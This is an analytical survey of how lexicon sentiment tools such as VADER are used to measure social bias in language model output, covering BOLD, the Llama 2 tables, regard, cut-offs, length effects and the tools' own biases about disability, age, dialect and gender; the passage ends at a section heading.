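The best-known set of prompts for this procedure is the Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset (*BOLD*). Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) built it from the opening words of 23,679 sentences in English Wikipedia, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". They wanted natural prompts because hand-picked ones can provoke the bias a researcher is looking for. The prompts cover 43 groups in five domains: profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. The gender prompts are all about actors and actresses, so that differences between professions are not mistaken for differences between men and women.

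Dhamala and colleagues had GPT-2, BERT and three versions of CTRL complete the prompts, and they kept the original Wikipedia sentences for comparison. Before scoring, they replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions and ideologies with "XYZ", so that the names themselves could not affect VADER's scores. They counted a text as positive if it scored 0.5 or higher and as negative if it scored -0.5 or lower.

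Across all six text sources, VADER classed 76.7% of the texts in the gender domain as neutral. It classed 6.9% of the texts about actors as negative, compared with 4.7% for actresses. The positive shares, 17.0% for actors and 17.8% for actresses, did not differ significantly. In the race domain, the negative share was 8.2% for texts about African Americans, 7.5% for European Americans, 7.0% for Hispanic and Latino Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans.

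The results for religion are less dependable because BOLD has only 29 prompts about atheism and 12 about Hinduism, each with texts from six sources. Atheism had the highest share of negative texts (13.2%, or 23 of 174) and Hinduism the lowest (1.4%, or one of 72).

To test VADER, Dhamala and colleagues had at least three online workers label each of 1,960 texts from the gender domain. VADER's label matched the majority label in 80.6% of cases, and the correlation was 0.52. The published figures imply that the workers judged about 76% of the texts neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have been nearly as accurate as VADER.

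VADER did worst on negative texts, which matter most in a bias test. It found 53% of the texts that people called negative, and people agreed with only 46% of its negative labels. If both rates are the same for actors and actresses, the true negative shares would be about 6.0% and 4.1%, so there would still be a gap. But the check pooled the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the rates are the same.

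### Is a good score high, near zero or equal?

Developers soon adopted the procedure. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 language models, gives average VADER scores for BOLD's groups. The table shows three models' results for gender and race. Llama 2-Chat is the version fine-tuned for conversation.

| Group | Llama 2 (70B) | Llama 2-Chat (70B) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| American actors | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
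| American actresses | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Asian Americans | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| African Americans | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| European Americans | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The report says ChatGPT's scores tend to be more neutral. That is true for race, but ChatGPT has the highest score of any tested model for both actors and actresses. Both the race prompts and the actor and actress prompts come from articles about people, so a change in attitude probably doesn't explain the jump. The answers may have differed in length or format.

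According to *Llama 2*, a positive score indicates a positive sentiment "towards the population mentioned in the prompt". VADER doesn't identify whom a sentence is about, so its score can't show this. Meta also scored each prompt together with the model's continuation. If the Wikipedia openings used as prompts are more positive for actresses than for actors, they add to the gap in scores even though no model wrote them.

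*Code Llama* (2023) reports the same test for Meta's programming models. Across five religions (Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Sikhism), the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama averaged about 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the Llama 2 model of the same size. Further training on code probably made the model's prose drier, and is unlikely to have made the model less friendly to all five religions at once.

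Studies also differ on which score is desirable. *AccessEval* treats a higher score as more favourable. *MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for detecting compliance risks during training, uses BOLD and treats an average closer to zero as better. By that rule, a model that averages 0.5 for each of two groups does worse than one that averages 0.1 for one group and -0.1 for the other, although only the second model's averages differ between the groups. *MASCRDM* also takes an average near zero as a sign of more neutral continuations, but a model would average zero if half its texts scored 0.8 and the other half -0.8, even though none of them would be neutral.

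For a bias test, the relevant question is whether the groups' scores are equal. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* subtracts one group's shares of positive, neutral and negative texts from the other's and averages the sizes of the three gaps:

average gap = (|Δpositive| + |Δneutral| + |Δnegative|) / 3.

Each group's shares add up to 100%, so the three gaps add up to zero, and the average absolute gap is always two thirds of the largest. For BOLD's actors and actresses, the gaps are about -0.7, -1.5 and 2.2 percentage points, and the average absolute gap is 1.5. This average is easy to compare between models, but the separate gaps are needed to see which group's text scores worse.

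Comparing a model's scores with those of human writing also helps, because some models write positively about everything. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored single sentences by people and by three models. The human sentences averaged 0.135, compared with 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's sentences about one group scored 0.26, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model favours that group.

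### How the cut-offs change the result

Many studies convert the scores into labels, but they use different cut-offs. VADER's authors count scores between -0.05 and 0.05 as neutral, as do Wald and Pfahler. BOLD uses -0.5 and 0.5. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* uses the same values as BOLD and justifies them in almost the same words, so it may have taken them from BOLD.

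*VLBiasBench* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses uneven limits of -0.3 and 0.5. They tested models that process both images and text, found that most answers scored above zero, and worried that an even limit would count some neutral answers as positive. The table applies all three choices to a text whose only scored word is *good*, one whose only scored word is *great*, and the earlier sentence about great food and horrible service.

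| Text | Compound score | Limits ±0.05 | Limits ±0.5 | Limits -0.3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One *good* | 0.44 | Positive | Neutral | Neutral |
| One *great* | 0.62 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Great food, but horrible service | -0.494 | Negative | Neutral | Negative |

The choice of limits can reverse a finding. Suppose 40% of a model's texts about group A contain one *good*, 20% of its texts about group B contain one *great*, and the rest contain no scored words. With the narrow limits, 40% of the texts about A and 20% of those about B are positive, so the model seems to favour A. With BOLD's limits, the shares are 0% and 20%, so it seems to favour B.

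Average scores avoid this problem because they need no cut-off. In the example, they are 0.18 for A and 0.12 for B. Wang and colleagues ranked their models both by average scores and by shares based on their cut-offs, and the two rankings were almost identical. The choice of cut-off probably matters less when models differ greatly, but a researcher can only know this by trying more than one.

### Long answers and very short ones

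VADER adds up the valences in a text before it compresses the sum into a compound score, so the text's length can affect its score. One *good* scores 0.44 and two score 0.70. Ten have a sum of 19 and score 0.98, but the tenth adds almost nothing to that score.

VADER can score a longer answer as more positive even when the mix of words is the same. A paragraph with three positive words at 1.9 and one negative word at -2.5 has a sum of 3.2 and a score of 0.64. Four such paragraphs together have a sum of 12.8 and a score of 0.96. If a model writes one such paragraph about one group and four about another, the second group will seem to get better treatment.

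The compression can also hide a real difference. If the sums for two groups are 2 and 3, the scores are 0.46 and 0.61. If both answers are longer and the sums are 8 and 9, the scores are 0.90 and 0.92. The sums differ by 1 in both cases, but the gap between the scores is about eight times smaller in the second. In the *Llama 2* results, the gap between actors and actresses shrank from 0.16 to 0.05 after fine-tuning. The chat model may treat the two groups more equally, but higher sums would also narrow the gap, and the averages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

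Text length probably has little effect on VADER's scores in some of the studies, because their texts were short. Wald and Pfahler limited theirs to between 25 and 50 words, and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* allowed at most 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But chat models often write several hundred words, and VADER rarely scored long texts near the middle of its scale when Morsy and colleagues tested it on hospital notes.

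The evidence from chat models is less direct. Most of Llama 2-Chat's group averages for race, gender and religion lie between 0.35 and 0.65, well below the upper limit, but the individual scores could still be close to the limits. For example, if three quarters of the answers scored 0.95 and the rest scored -0.85, the average would be 0.5. A histogram would show how the scores are spread.

Reading the score as strength of feeling makes the problem worse. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) has language models act as voters and give reasons for their views on transit proposals, and it uses the compound score partly as a sign of how strongly they hold those views. A voter who gives the same reasons at greater length would seem to hold its views more strongly.

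Very short answers have the opposite effect, because a text with few scored words stays near zero. In VLBiasBench, InstructBLIP-flan-t5-xxl had the smallest difference between racial groups of all 17 models, at 0.014. Wang and colleagues read its answers and found them extremely brief. A smaller version of the same model followed the instructions and had the largest difference, at 0.225. The larger version may be fairer, but an unhelpful answer also leaves little room for bias to appear.

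A researcher can reduce these effects by scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results, as the study of African-American Vernacular English does. BOLD has another lexicon measure that works similarly. It gives each word a value *w* on scales such as valence or fear and calculates

text score = Σ sgn(*w*)*w*² / Σ |*w*|,

where sgn(*w*) is the sign of *w*. Words with stronger values count for more, but repeating the same mix of words leaves the score unchanged. Neither approach helps if the words themselves are a poor guide to how a text treats a group.

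### Tone and regard

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard to measure how a text presents a person, separately from its overall tone. Its example "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has a negative tone but shows XYZ in a good light. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has a positive tone but shows XYZ in a bad light. VADER scored "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral because the sentence has no obviously emotional words.

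To compare sentiment with regard, researchers had two older language models, including GPT-2, complete ten sentence openings for six groups: women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people. Five openings were about respect ("was known for") and five about occupation ("worked as"). For each opening and group, the researchers picked three completions that VADER scored as positive and three it scored as negative, for a total of 360. They replaced the group's name with "XYZ" and had three people label each text for both sentiment and regard.

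Under the annotation rules, "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" does not change XYZ's regard, because the murder reveals nothing about XYZ's character. Being fired lowers XYZ's regard, since people are usually fired for something they did, but being laid off does not. Removing mixed and nonsensical cases left 302 texts. The table shows how well the different labels correlated.

| Labels compared | Respect | Occupation | Both |
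|---|---|---|---|
| People's sentiment labels and people's regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and people's sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and people's regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In texts about respect, people's labels for sentiment and regard agree closely, so VADER's weaker match with regard comes mostly from errors in scoring sentiment, and a better sentiment tool would fix much of it. In texts about occupation, even people's sentiment labels match regard only moderately, because a text can mention a job that carries prestige or stigma without using any emotional words.

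These correlations may be higher than they would be on ordinary output, because the sample contains only texts that VADER had scored as positive or negative. Leaving out the middle of a scale tends to raise a correlation, and about three quarters of BOLD's gender texts were neutral. This may be one reason VADER's correlation with people's sentiment labels was 0.74 here and 0.52 in BOLD.

The choice between sentiment and regard can change which group appears favoured. In BOLD, VADER rated slightly more texts about actresses than about actors as positive. A regard classifier rated more texts about actors as positive in all six sources, by 1.5 to 10.3 percentage points. For negative texts, the two tools gave mostly the same result. The regard classifier rated a larger share of texts about actors as negative in every source except GPT-2, where the shares were 28% for actors and 33% for actresses.

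This does not prove that the regard classifier is right. Sheng and colleagues trained it on 212 sentences and tested it on 30, where its accuracy was just under 80%. Its training sentences also look quite different from Wikipedia's. Regard is also limited as a concept, because annotators judge what most people would think. Under the guidelines, a doctor counts as positive, a waitress as neutral and an escort as negative. Regard scores can therefore show that a model gives one group less prestigious jobs, but they depend on the majority's view of which jobs deserve respect.

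### Accurate bad news and polite insults

A negative tone is not enough to establish bias, as text about persecution shows most clearly. BOLD's examples of negative sentiment include one text about someone "arrested for his political views and was imprisoned multiple times" and another that describes an actor as a serial killer. VADER puts both in the same class, but only the second presents the person as bad. An accurate answer about slavery, or about the murder of Jews under the Nazis, has to use words like *killed* and *violence*. A model that left these events out would get a better score, though its answers would be less informative.

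Illness has a similar effect. Wald and Pfahler found lower scores from the models they had fine-tuned on discussions of COVID-19, and they point out that people who discuss a disease will mention symptoms and death. These mentions lower the scores for every group, so they need not distort a comparison between groups within one model. They can distort it if the model mentions illness more often for one group than for another. Several of their models mentioned mental illness more often in texts about transgender people. That frequency may itself be a stereotype, so a researcher cannot simply dismiss the low score and has to read what the texts say about the illness.

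A group's name can also affect the score. The original GPT-Neo averaged 0.427 for rich people and 0.007 for poor people, by far the largest gap within any of its categories. Wald and Pfahler note that *rich* counts as positive and *poor* as negative, and that a model tends to repeat words from the prompt. Suppose the two words had valences of 2 and -2. Repeating the word once in an otherwise neutral text would then give a score of 0.46 or -0.46, a difference of 0.92. If the model did this in 46% of its answers, repetition alone would produce the whole gap of 0.42. Replacing group names before scoring, as BOLD does, removes this effect and takes almost no work.

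VADER can also give demeaning text a positive score, because it measures tone and misses condescension when the words are friendly. One of Wald and Pfahler's models wrote that stupid women outnumber stupid men and that one of the guys could help a woman understand. VADER scored this 0.649, presumably because of words such as *like* and *help*.

The *Llama 2* report includes answers in which the chat model declines a question and explains that people should be respectful and avoid assumptions about race or ethnicity. Such advice contains many approving words. If a model gives it more often when a prompt mentions Muslims, the score for Muslims will rise whether or not the model describes them more favourably. Islam and Sikhism had the largest increases in average sentiment score after fine-tuning. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Islam's average rose from 0.35 to 0.71. Such advice could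 account for part of these increases, though the averages do not show how common it was.

Some differences in treatment have little to do with sentiment. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) measures how much agency and certainty language models express in persuasive messages for different demographic groups, and how often the messages give commands. None of these measures correlated significantly with VADER's scores. If a model gave older people orders and offered younger people choices in an equally pleasant tone, VADER would show no bias.

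### What the agreement with other tools proves

Despite these problems, VADER is fast, free and always gives the same score to the same text. In VLBiasBench, 17 models gave about 470,000 answers to 29,348 open-ended questions, though GPT-4o answered only a tenth of the questions because of its cost. Scoring all the answers with a commercial language model or human raters would have been expensive. Wang and colleagues also argue that biased answers usually contain clearly emotional words, so a word list can detect most of them.

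Each model saw generated images of people and had to write a story about them. The instructions asked for "a certain emotional tendency" because most models just described the picture when given a more neutral request. The measure of bias is the highest group's average VADER score minus the lowest group's. This measures bias when a user asks for emotion, and models may be more or less biased in everyday use.

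The main support for VADER is that other methods rank the models in nearly the same order. On a tenth of the race questions, VADER's ranking had a correlation of 0.978 with the ranking from GPT-4's sentiment scores and 0.974 with the ranking from human ratings of bias. Wang and colleagues also compared VADER with SiEBERT, a neural sentiment classifier that takes the whole sentence into account. The correlation calculated from their published ranks is 0.97 for race and 0.99 for gender.

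The SiEBERT results for race appear to contain a copying error. For six consecutive models, the printed value is identical to VADER's value for gender, and for five of them it contradicts the rank printed beside it. Otter, for example, has the fourth-highest value but is ranked eighth. Ranking the models by the printed values still gives a correlation of 0.92, so the error does not overturn the conclusion.

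Agreement about the range is weaker evidence than it seems, because the range does not show which group has the lowest score. If two groups score 0.5 and 0.3 with VADER but 0.3 and 0.5 with SiEBERT, both ranges are 0.2, so the model would appear equally biased with either tool, but against a different group. A better test would compare the scores group by group.

The range also tends to grow with the number of groups, even if a model treats them all alike, because their averages differ by chance. If the averages are equally precise, the range expected from chance alone is about 1.1 standard errors for two genders and 3.6 for the benchmark's 18 categories of profession. This does not affect a ranking of models on a single attribute, such as gender, but a larger range for profession than for gender does not prove a larger bias.

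VADER and SiEBERT may also share an error. Both measure sentiment, so both would presumably give a low score to an accurate story about a refugee whose family was murdered. If one model writes such stories about Middle Eastern people and another writes bland captions, both tools will rank the first model as more biased. Short answers can also cause a shared error. InstructBLIP-flan-t5-xxl comes last in the race rankings from VADER, SiEBERT, GPT-4 and the human raters, and very short answers would produce that result with any of these methods.

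The human ratings are the strongest evidence because the raters judged bias directly, on a scale from 0 to 4, rather than just tone. The ratings make it likely that VADER's range can usefully rank these particular models on this task. Three raters scored each answer, from a pool of eight people with a professional background in social fairness. They tended to agree less on the models they found most biased. The published comparison is also between whole models, so it does not show that VADER and the raters identified the same answers as biased.

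Surveys provide another check on VADER's scores. *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?* (2024) asked chat models how one nationality, religion or ethnic group feels about another and scored the answers with VADER. The scores correlated positively with social survey results in every case, usually above 0.3 for nationality. Survey results, unlike SiEBERT's scores, can't contain the same misreadings of words as VADER's, so VADER must be detecting something real in the answers. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, far too little to support a conclusion about any one pair of groups.

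A harder test would use texts whose tone doesn't match how they treat the people they describe, such as sympathetic accounts of persecution and politely worded insults. Wang and colleagues expect sentiment analysis with large language models to become the more reasonable choice as models become better aligned with human values. If biased answers come to contain fewer openly emotional words, the rankings of these older models will be weak evidence of how well VADER works on newer ones.

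## Do lexicon tools make different errors for different groups of people?

When a sentiment tool makes different mistakes for two groups, it can show a gap where there is none. The size of this false gap depends on the kind of mistake and on how common negative texts are.

### What errors do to a measured gap

Suppose a share *p* of the texts about a group is truly negative. The tool finds a share *Se* of these texts (its sensitivity) and correctly clears a share *Sp* of all the others (its specificity). The share of texts it reports as negative is then

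measured = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*),

where the second part consists of false alarms. If *Se* and *Sp* are the same for groups A and B, the measured gap between them is

(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)(*p*_A − *p*_B).

With *Se* = 0.8 and *Sp* = 0.95, true shares of 20% and 10% become measured shares of 20% and 12.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5 but keeps its direction. The measured gap can't be larger than *Se* times the true gap. BOLD checked VADER against human raters and found that it detected only 53% of the negative texts, so on similar texts the measured gap would be at most 53% of the true one.

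Unequal error rates can create a false gap between groups. Suppose 10% of the texts are negative for both groups and sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B. The tool then labels 12.5% of A's texts and 21.5% of B's texts negative. The 10-point difference in specificity creates a false gap of 9 points, while the same difference in sensitivity would create a gap of only 1 point, because sensitivity affects only the 10% of texts that are negative. When negative texts are rare, unequal false alarms therefore distort the comparison more than unequal misses do. The group's own name is an obvious source of false alarms.

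### When the lexicon lists an identity term

If the lexicon lists an identity term, VADER adds the term's valence, adjusted for things like negation, to every sentence that contains it. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical term with a valence of -1.5.

| Other scored words in the sentence | Compound score without the term | Compound score with the term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | -0.36 |
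| One *great* | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| One *horrible* | -0.54 | -0.72 |

VADER's cut-offs are so narrow that mentioning the group by this name makes any otherwise neutral sentence negative. If VADER would otherwise classify 95% of a group's harmless texts correctly, and the term turns a tenth of those into false alarms, specificity falls to about 85%, as it did for group B above.

VADER has valences for some words that describe groups, such as *rich* and *poor*, but it doesn't seem to have a negative valence for *black*. Andrade, Nery and colleagues scored "You're black" and "You're white" in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, and VADER's negative score was 0 for both. TextBlob, another lexicon-based tool, gave "You're white" 0 and "You're black" -0.17.

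Narayanan Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, found that TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a black person" at -0.16. Replacing *black* with *blind* gave a score of -0.50, and replacing it with *tall* gave 0. TextBlob evidently attaches a negative value to *black* and *blind* even in a plain description of a neighbour.

Researchers can find such entries before a test by looking up each identity term, and each word within it, in the lexicon. If a lexicon has no valences, such as MPQA, a program that only counts negative words would treat an identity term labeled negative the same as *horrible*.

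### Disability and age

To test for disability bias, Narayanan Venkit and Wilson collected 70 sentences from Reddit and 141 from Twitter that mentioned disability. They replaced *disability* and *disabled* with other terms and scored the results. VADER's average score for the tweets was -0.21 with clinical terms such as *depression* and *hearing loss*, and -0.10 with terms common on social media, such as *deaf* and *blind*. The average was 0.04 with terms for people without disabilities, such as *neurotypical*, and 0.07 with ordinary adjectives such as *tall*.

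The Reddit averages were lower for both kinds of disability terms, at -0.31 and -0.18. However, the published Reddit figures for VADER are identical to those for DistilBERT, a small neural classifier. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the results for tweets are safer to rely on.

The same research group also wrote its own test sentences, the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS). Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, describe a version with 1,920 sentences based on ten templates. Five templates are neutral, such as one about having a friend from the group, and five include an emotional word. For each set of terms, the table shows how much each tool's average score changed when sentences included one of the terms, compared with sentences that mentioned no group.

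| Tool | Clinical terms | Social media terms | Terms for people without disabilities | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | -0.25 | -0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.00 | -0.04 |
| Google Cloud | -0.04 | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.05 |
| DistilBERT | -0.13 | -0.15 | -0.06 | -0.05 |

The two lexicon tools were sensitive to different terms, so a result for one lexicon can't be assumed to hold for another. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools have a significant bias against people with disabilities. This conclusion is hard to accept for Google's tool, because its scores fell more for common adjectives than for either set of disability terms.

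They say the models learned the bias in training. That can't be true of VADER, because its valences come from people who rated single words. More likely, some clinical terms contain ordinary negative words, such as *depression* or the *loss* in *hearing loss*. The small drop for social media terms could even come from one entry. If four of the five terms had no valence, the fifth would need to lower scores by 0.25 on average to produce the overall figure of -0.05.

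The study's text and table differ on which set of disability terms changed 17% of VADER's labels and which changed 47%. The table, which gives 47% for the clinical terms, fits the other results better. Both numbers are Jaccard distances, which measure how much two sets differ, not the share of sentences that went from positive to negative. A sentence can also leave the positive set by becoming neutral. The published list of common adjectives includes *good* and *great*, which by themselves should raise VADER's average for neutral sentences by about 0.2. The reported rise over all sentences is 0.04, so the list may not match the sentences that the researchers scored.

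A larger problem is that the study treats any drop in score as bias, without asking people how positive or negative the sentences are. A neutral score is clearly right for "I have a deaf friend". But a sentence about a friend with depression reports an illness, and many readers would find it sad without thinking less of the friend. VADER's score drops most for terms like this, where it is least clear that the tool is wrong.

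Age terms partly avoid this problem, since a writer can call a person *old* or *young* without reporting bad news. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences containing *old*, *older* or *oldest* from a community of older bloggers and made a second version of each with *young*, *younger* or *youngest*. They ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools, including VADER.

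The headline result is that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to be rated positive than the "old" ones, meaning that their ratio of positive to neutral answers was 1.66 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.11). At that ratio, a tool that gave no negative answers and rated 50% of the "old" sentences positive would rate 62% of the "young" sentences positive.

The 1.66 applies only to lexicon-based tools validated on text other than social media, although Díaz and colleagues present the result as one for all the tools. Their statistical model lets the effect of *young* vary with the type of tool, and this type is the baseline. For tools trained on labeled text, the model multiplies 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or practically no effect. For lexicon-based tools validated on social media, it multiplies 1.66 by 0.84, which gives about 1.39. In this test, the lexicons had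 the clearer age bias.

Only four of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to give a positive answer for *young*, and three of those four were lexicon-based. For EmoLex, another name for the NRC Emotion Lexicon, the ratio of positive to neutral answers was 3.18 times as high. Díaz and colleagues place VADER in the baseline type along with EmoLex, so we can't tell from the estimate of 1.66 how large VADER's own effect is. If a tool only looks up words, its answer can change after such a swap only if it lists at least one of the words, so the cause of a lexicon's age bias is easy to find.

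Díaz and colleagues also tested sentiment tools with adjectives that word embeddings associate with age. For example, the "older" counterpart of *stubborn* was *obstinate*, and the "younger" one was *courageous*. Sentences with the "younger" adjectives got more positive scores. This may show an age stereotype in the embeddings, but it isn't evidence of an error in the tools, because *courageous* is a more positive word than *obstinate*.

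### The case for a list without identity terms

The best argument for using lexicons in bias tests is that they can't score a word they don't list. If a list contains neither *Syria* nor *Denmark*, replacing one with the other leaves the count of listed words unchanged. A trained classifier may have learned in training that sentences about Syria are usually negative, and it can then give a harmless sentence a lower score. In an example from Andrade and colleagues, Flair, a trained sentiment classifier, scored a sentence in standard English at 0.98 and a version in African American English, with a reclaimed slur in place of *friends*, at -0.73. VADER's negative score was 0 for both.

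Díaz and colleagues showed how a classifier picks up such associations. They trained one on more than a million tweets, then trained it again without the 13,781 tweets that contained *old* or *young*. They tested both versions on 169 new pairs of sentences. The first version was more confident that a sentence was positive when it contained *young* instead of *old*, by an average of 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second version, the difference was 0.006. A classifier with no examples of a word treats it much as a lexicon treats a word it doesn't list.

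Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, used a word count for this reason. They had language models continue sentence openings that differed only in a country, an occupation or a person's name, and generated 1,000 continuations for each opening. They scored the continuations with Google's sentiment tool, with a classifier based on BERT, and with a count of the positive words *p* and negative words *n* from Hu and Liu's list:

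score = *p* / (*p* + *n*).

A text without any listed words scores 0.5. Unlike VADER's compound score, this score doesn't rise when a text repeats the same mix of words. It is crude, since a text whose only listed word is *good* gets the highest possible score of 1.

To compare two groups, Huang and colleagues used the Wasserstein-1 distance between their scores, which avoids having to choose a cut-off. For every possible cut-off τ between 0 and 1, it takes the difference between the groups' shares of texts above the cut-off, and then averages the differences:

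distance = average over τ of |P(*S*_A > τ) − P(*S*_B > τ)|.

Suppose 40% of the texts about group A and 20% of those about group B score 1, and the rest score 0.5. The share of texts scoring above a cut-off differs between the groups by 20 percentage points for cut-offs between 0.5 and 1 and is equal for lower cut-offs, so the distance is 0.1. For comparison, GPT-2's continuations about bakers and accountants had a distance of 0.13 when scored with Google's tool.

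Huang and colleagues then trained their models further to make the sentiment more equal. One of their two methods used sentiment labels from Google's tool, so a fall in bias on that tool might only have meant that the models had adapted to it. The BERT classifier and the word count provided independent checks. All three measures showed less bias after the training, and usually less still when the training put more weight on fairness.

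The count is particularly informative because, according to Huang and colleagues, it contains none of the words they swapped. If its distance falls, the models must have changed the opinion words they write about the groups. A small test with human raters supports this. The distance based on the raters' scores fell from 0.333 to 0.056 for texts about designers and accountants, and from 0.291 to 0.155 for texts about Libya and Iceland.

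This independence comes with lower accuracy. On film reviews, the count was right 69.6% of the time and the BERT classifier 92.7%, though the classifier had been trained on reviews from the same collection. On 100 sentences written by a language model, the correlation with human ratings was 0.67 for the count, 0.75 for Google and 0.79 for BERT. These differences are smaller, and 100 sentences are too few to estimate them precisely. A less accurate tool can still be better for comparing groups if its errors are more equal across them, because equal errors only shrink the measured gap. But Huang and colleagues did not measure accuracy separately for each country or occupation, so they did not show that the count's errors were equal.

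### When topic or dialect defeats the defence

The defence is strongest when researchers change only the name in a fixed text. A name that isn't in the lexicon then has no effect on a simple word count. It changes VADER's compound score only in odd cases, such as when a multi-word name pushes a negation outside the three words the program checks. When a model writes the text, however, the other words change too, and any of them may be in the lexicon.

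One reason is the topic of the text, which also lowered VADER's scores for texts about illness and persecution. Narayanan Venkit and Wilson cite earlier research that found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction are over-represented in texts about mental illness, so a word list can score such texts as negative even if it has no entry for any illness. Huang and colleagues' results for countries have the same weakness. They picked ten countries whose names tended to produce the most positive or most negative text, including Syria, Iraq, Denmark and Iceland. Some of the difference in scores presumably comes from mentions of war, which all three sentiment tools would score as negative.

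Dialect can change both a tool's sensitivity and its specificity. Andrade and colleagues used a dictionary of African American English to count the dialect's expressions in each of 500 tweets, 634 YouTube film reviews and 181 interviews. They then estimated how this count affected each tool's score, holding features such as swear words constant.

| Tool | Tweets | YouTube reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
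| VADER, negative score | 0.093 | 0.062 | Not significant |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 0.224 | 0.249 | 0.329 |

Perspective is a trained Google tool that detects toxic language, so its scores measure something different from VADER's. Each coefficient compares the texts with the most expressions to those with the fewest. If the VADER figure for tweets is an ordinary logistic regression coefficient, it would raise a negative score of 10% to about 10.9%. This small effect supports Andrade and colleagues' view that lexicon-based tools tend to be less biased against the dialect than trained ones.

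The count of expressions is a doubtful measure of dialect, though. The interviews with white speakers from Ohio averaged 480 of these expressions each, compared with 434 in the interviews with African Americans, so many of the entries are evidently common in other kinds of English too. The study also has no human labels of the texts' sentiment, so it can show that scores differ but not which ones are wrong.

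A score of 0 can also mean that VADER recognised nothing. It gave 0 to both "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you", which looks fair, but it would also give 0 to an insult written entirely in unlisted spellings. Andrade and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 18% of the terms in the African American tweets are missing from a standard English dictionary. Suppose 30% of the texts in two dialects are negative and *Sp* is 0.95 for both, but *Se* is 0.8 for the standard dialect and 0.5 for the other. The tool would label 27.5% of the standard-dialect texts as negative, but only 18.5% of the others. The texts in the other dialect would seem less negative only because the lexicon missed more of their words.

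Words that a community has reclaimed can cause the opposite error. If the lexicon lists such a word as negative, it will wrongly score friendly uses as negative. The older bloggers whom Díaz and colleagues studied had begun to use *gray* with pride, as in "Go gray!" A trained classifier would also need new examples to learn this use.

### Emotions in posts by men and women

Errors can also differ between writers who use the same dialect. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (January 2026), Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues analysed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel. Users had tagged each post with a mood, such as *lonely* or *excited*, and stated their gender. The researchers counted a valence error when a tool classified a post as positive but its mood tag was negative, or the reverse.

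The study tested three lexicon tools (VADER, the NRC Emotion Lexicon and LIWC) and six trained classifiers, each on positive and negative posts separately. In all 18 comparisons, valence errors were significantly more common on men's posts. Nine language models from 2024 and 2025 showed the same difference, although that part of the study was exploratory and included only models small enough to run locally. On this evidence, replacing a lexicon with a language model would not remove the difference.

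To estimate the practical effect, Smirnov and colleagues assumed that men and women express an emotion equally often and calculated how much more of it a tool would detect in women's posts. If *e* is the error rate for women and *e* + Δ the rate for men, the difference is

*k* = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − Δ) − 1.

The measure *k* is women's sensitivity divided by men's, minus 1. If a tool detects 60% of cases for women and 50% for men, *k* is 20%. The average *k* over all tools ranged from 3.8% for *annoyed* to 23.7% for *excited*. In 48% of the combinations of tool and mood, *k* was above 10%.

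The formula compares a group of all women with a group of all men. The effect is much smaller between mixed groups. With the same sensitivities, a group that is 60% women would seem to express the emotion only 1.8% more often than one that is 50% women. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which would change the measured difference.

The differences may come from the writing as much as from the tools. In a separate collection of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, human readers guessed the writer's emotion wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. If men state their feelings less openly, any reader or tool will miss more of those feelings. A TalkLife post can also have neutral text and a sad tag. A tool that labels such a post neutral describes the text correctly but misses the feeling.

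This evidence concerns texts written by men and women, but most bias tests of language models score texts about men and women. The same model writes all of those texts, so differences between human writers don't automatically carry over. They could matter if a researcher asks the model to write as a man and then as a woman. The model could express the same amount of sadness in both roles but less openly as a man, and the tool would then find less sadness in the texts it wrote as a man.

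## What can replace or correct lexicon labels?

The most direct way to correct a doubtful label is to ask people to rate the word again as it appears in the test. For the 400 neutral words that Garg and colleagues used, 20 raters per word would give 8,000 judgements, less than a tenth of what VADER's makers collected. Subtler categories need trained raters. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists did not agree well when sorting evaluative language in TED talks into feelings, judgements of people and opinions of things.

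### Keeping the disagreement

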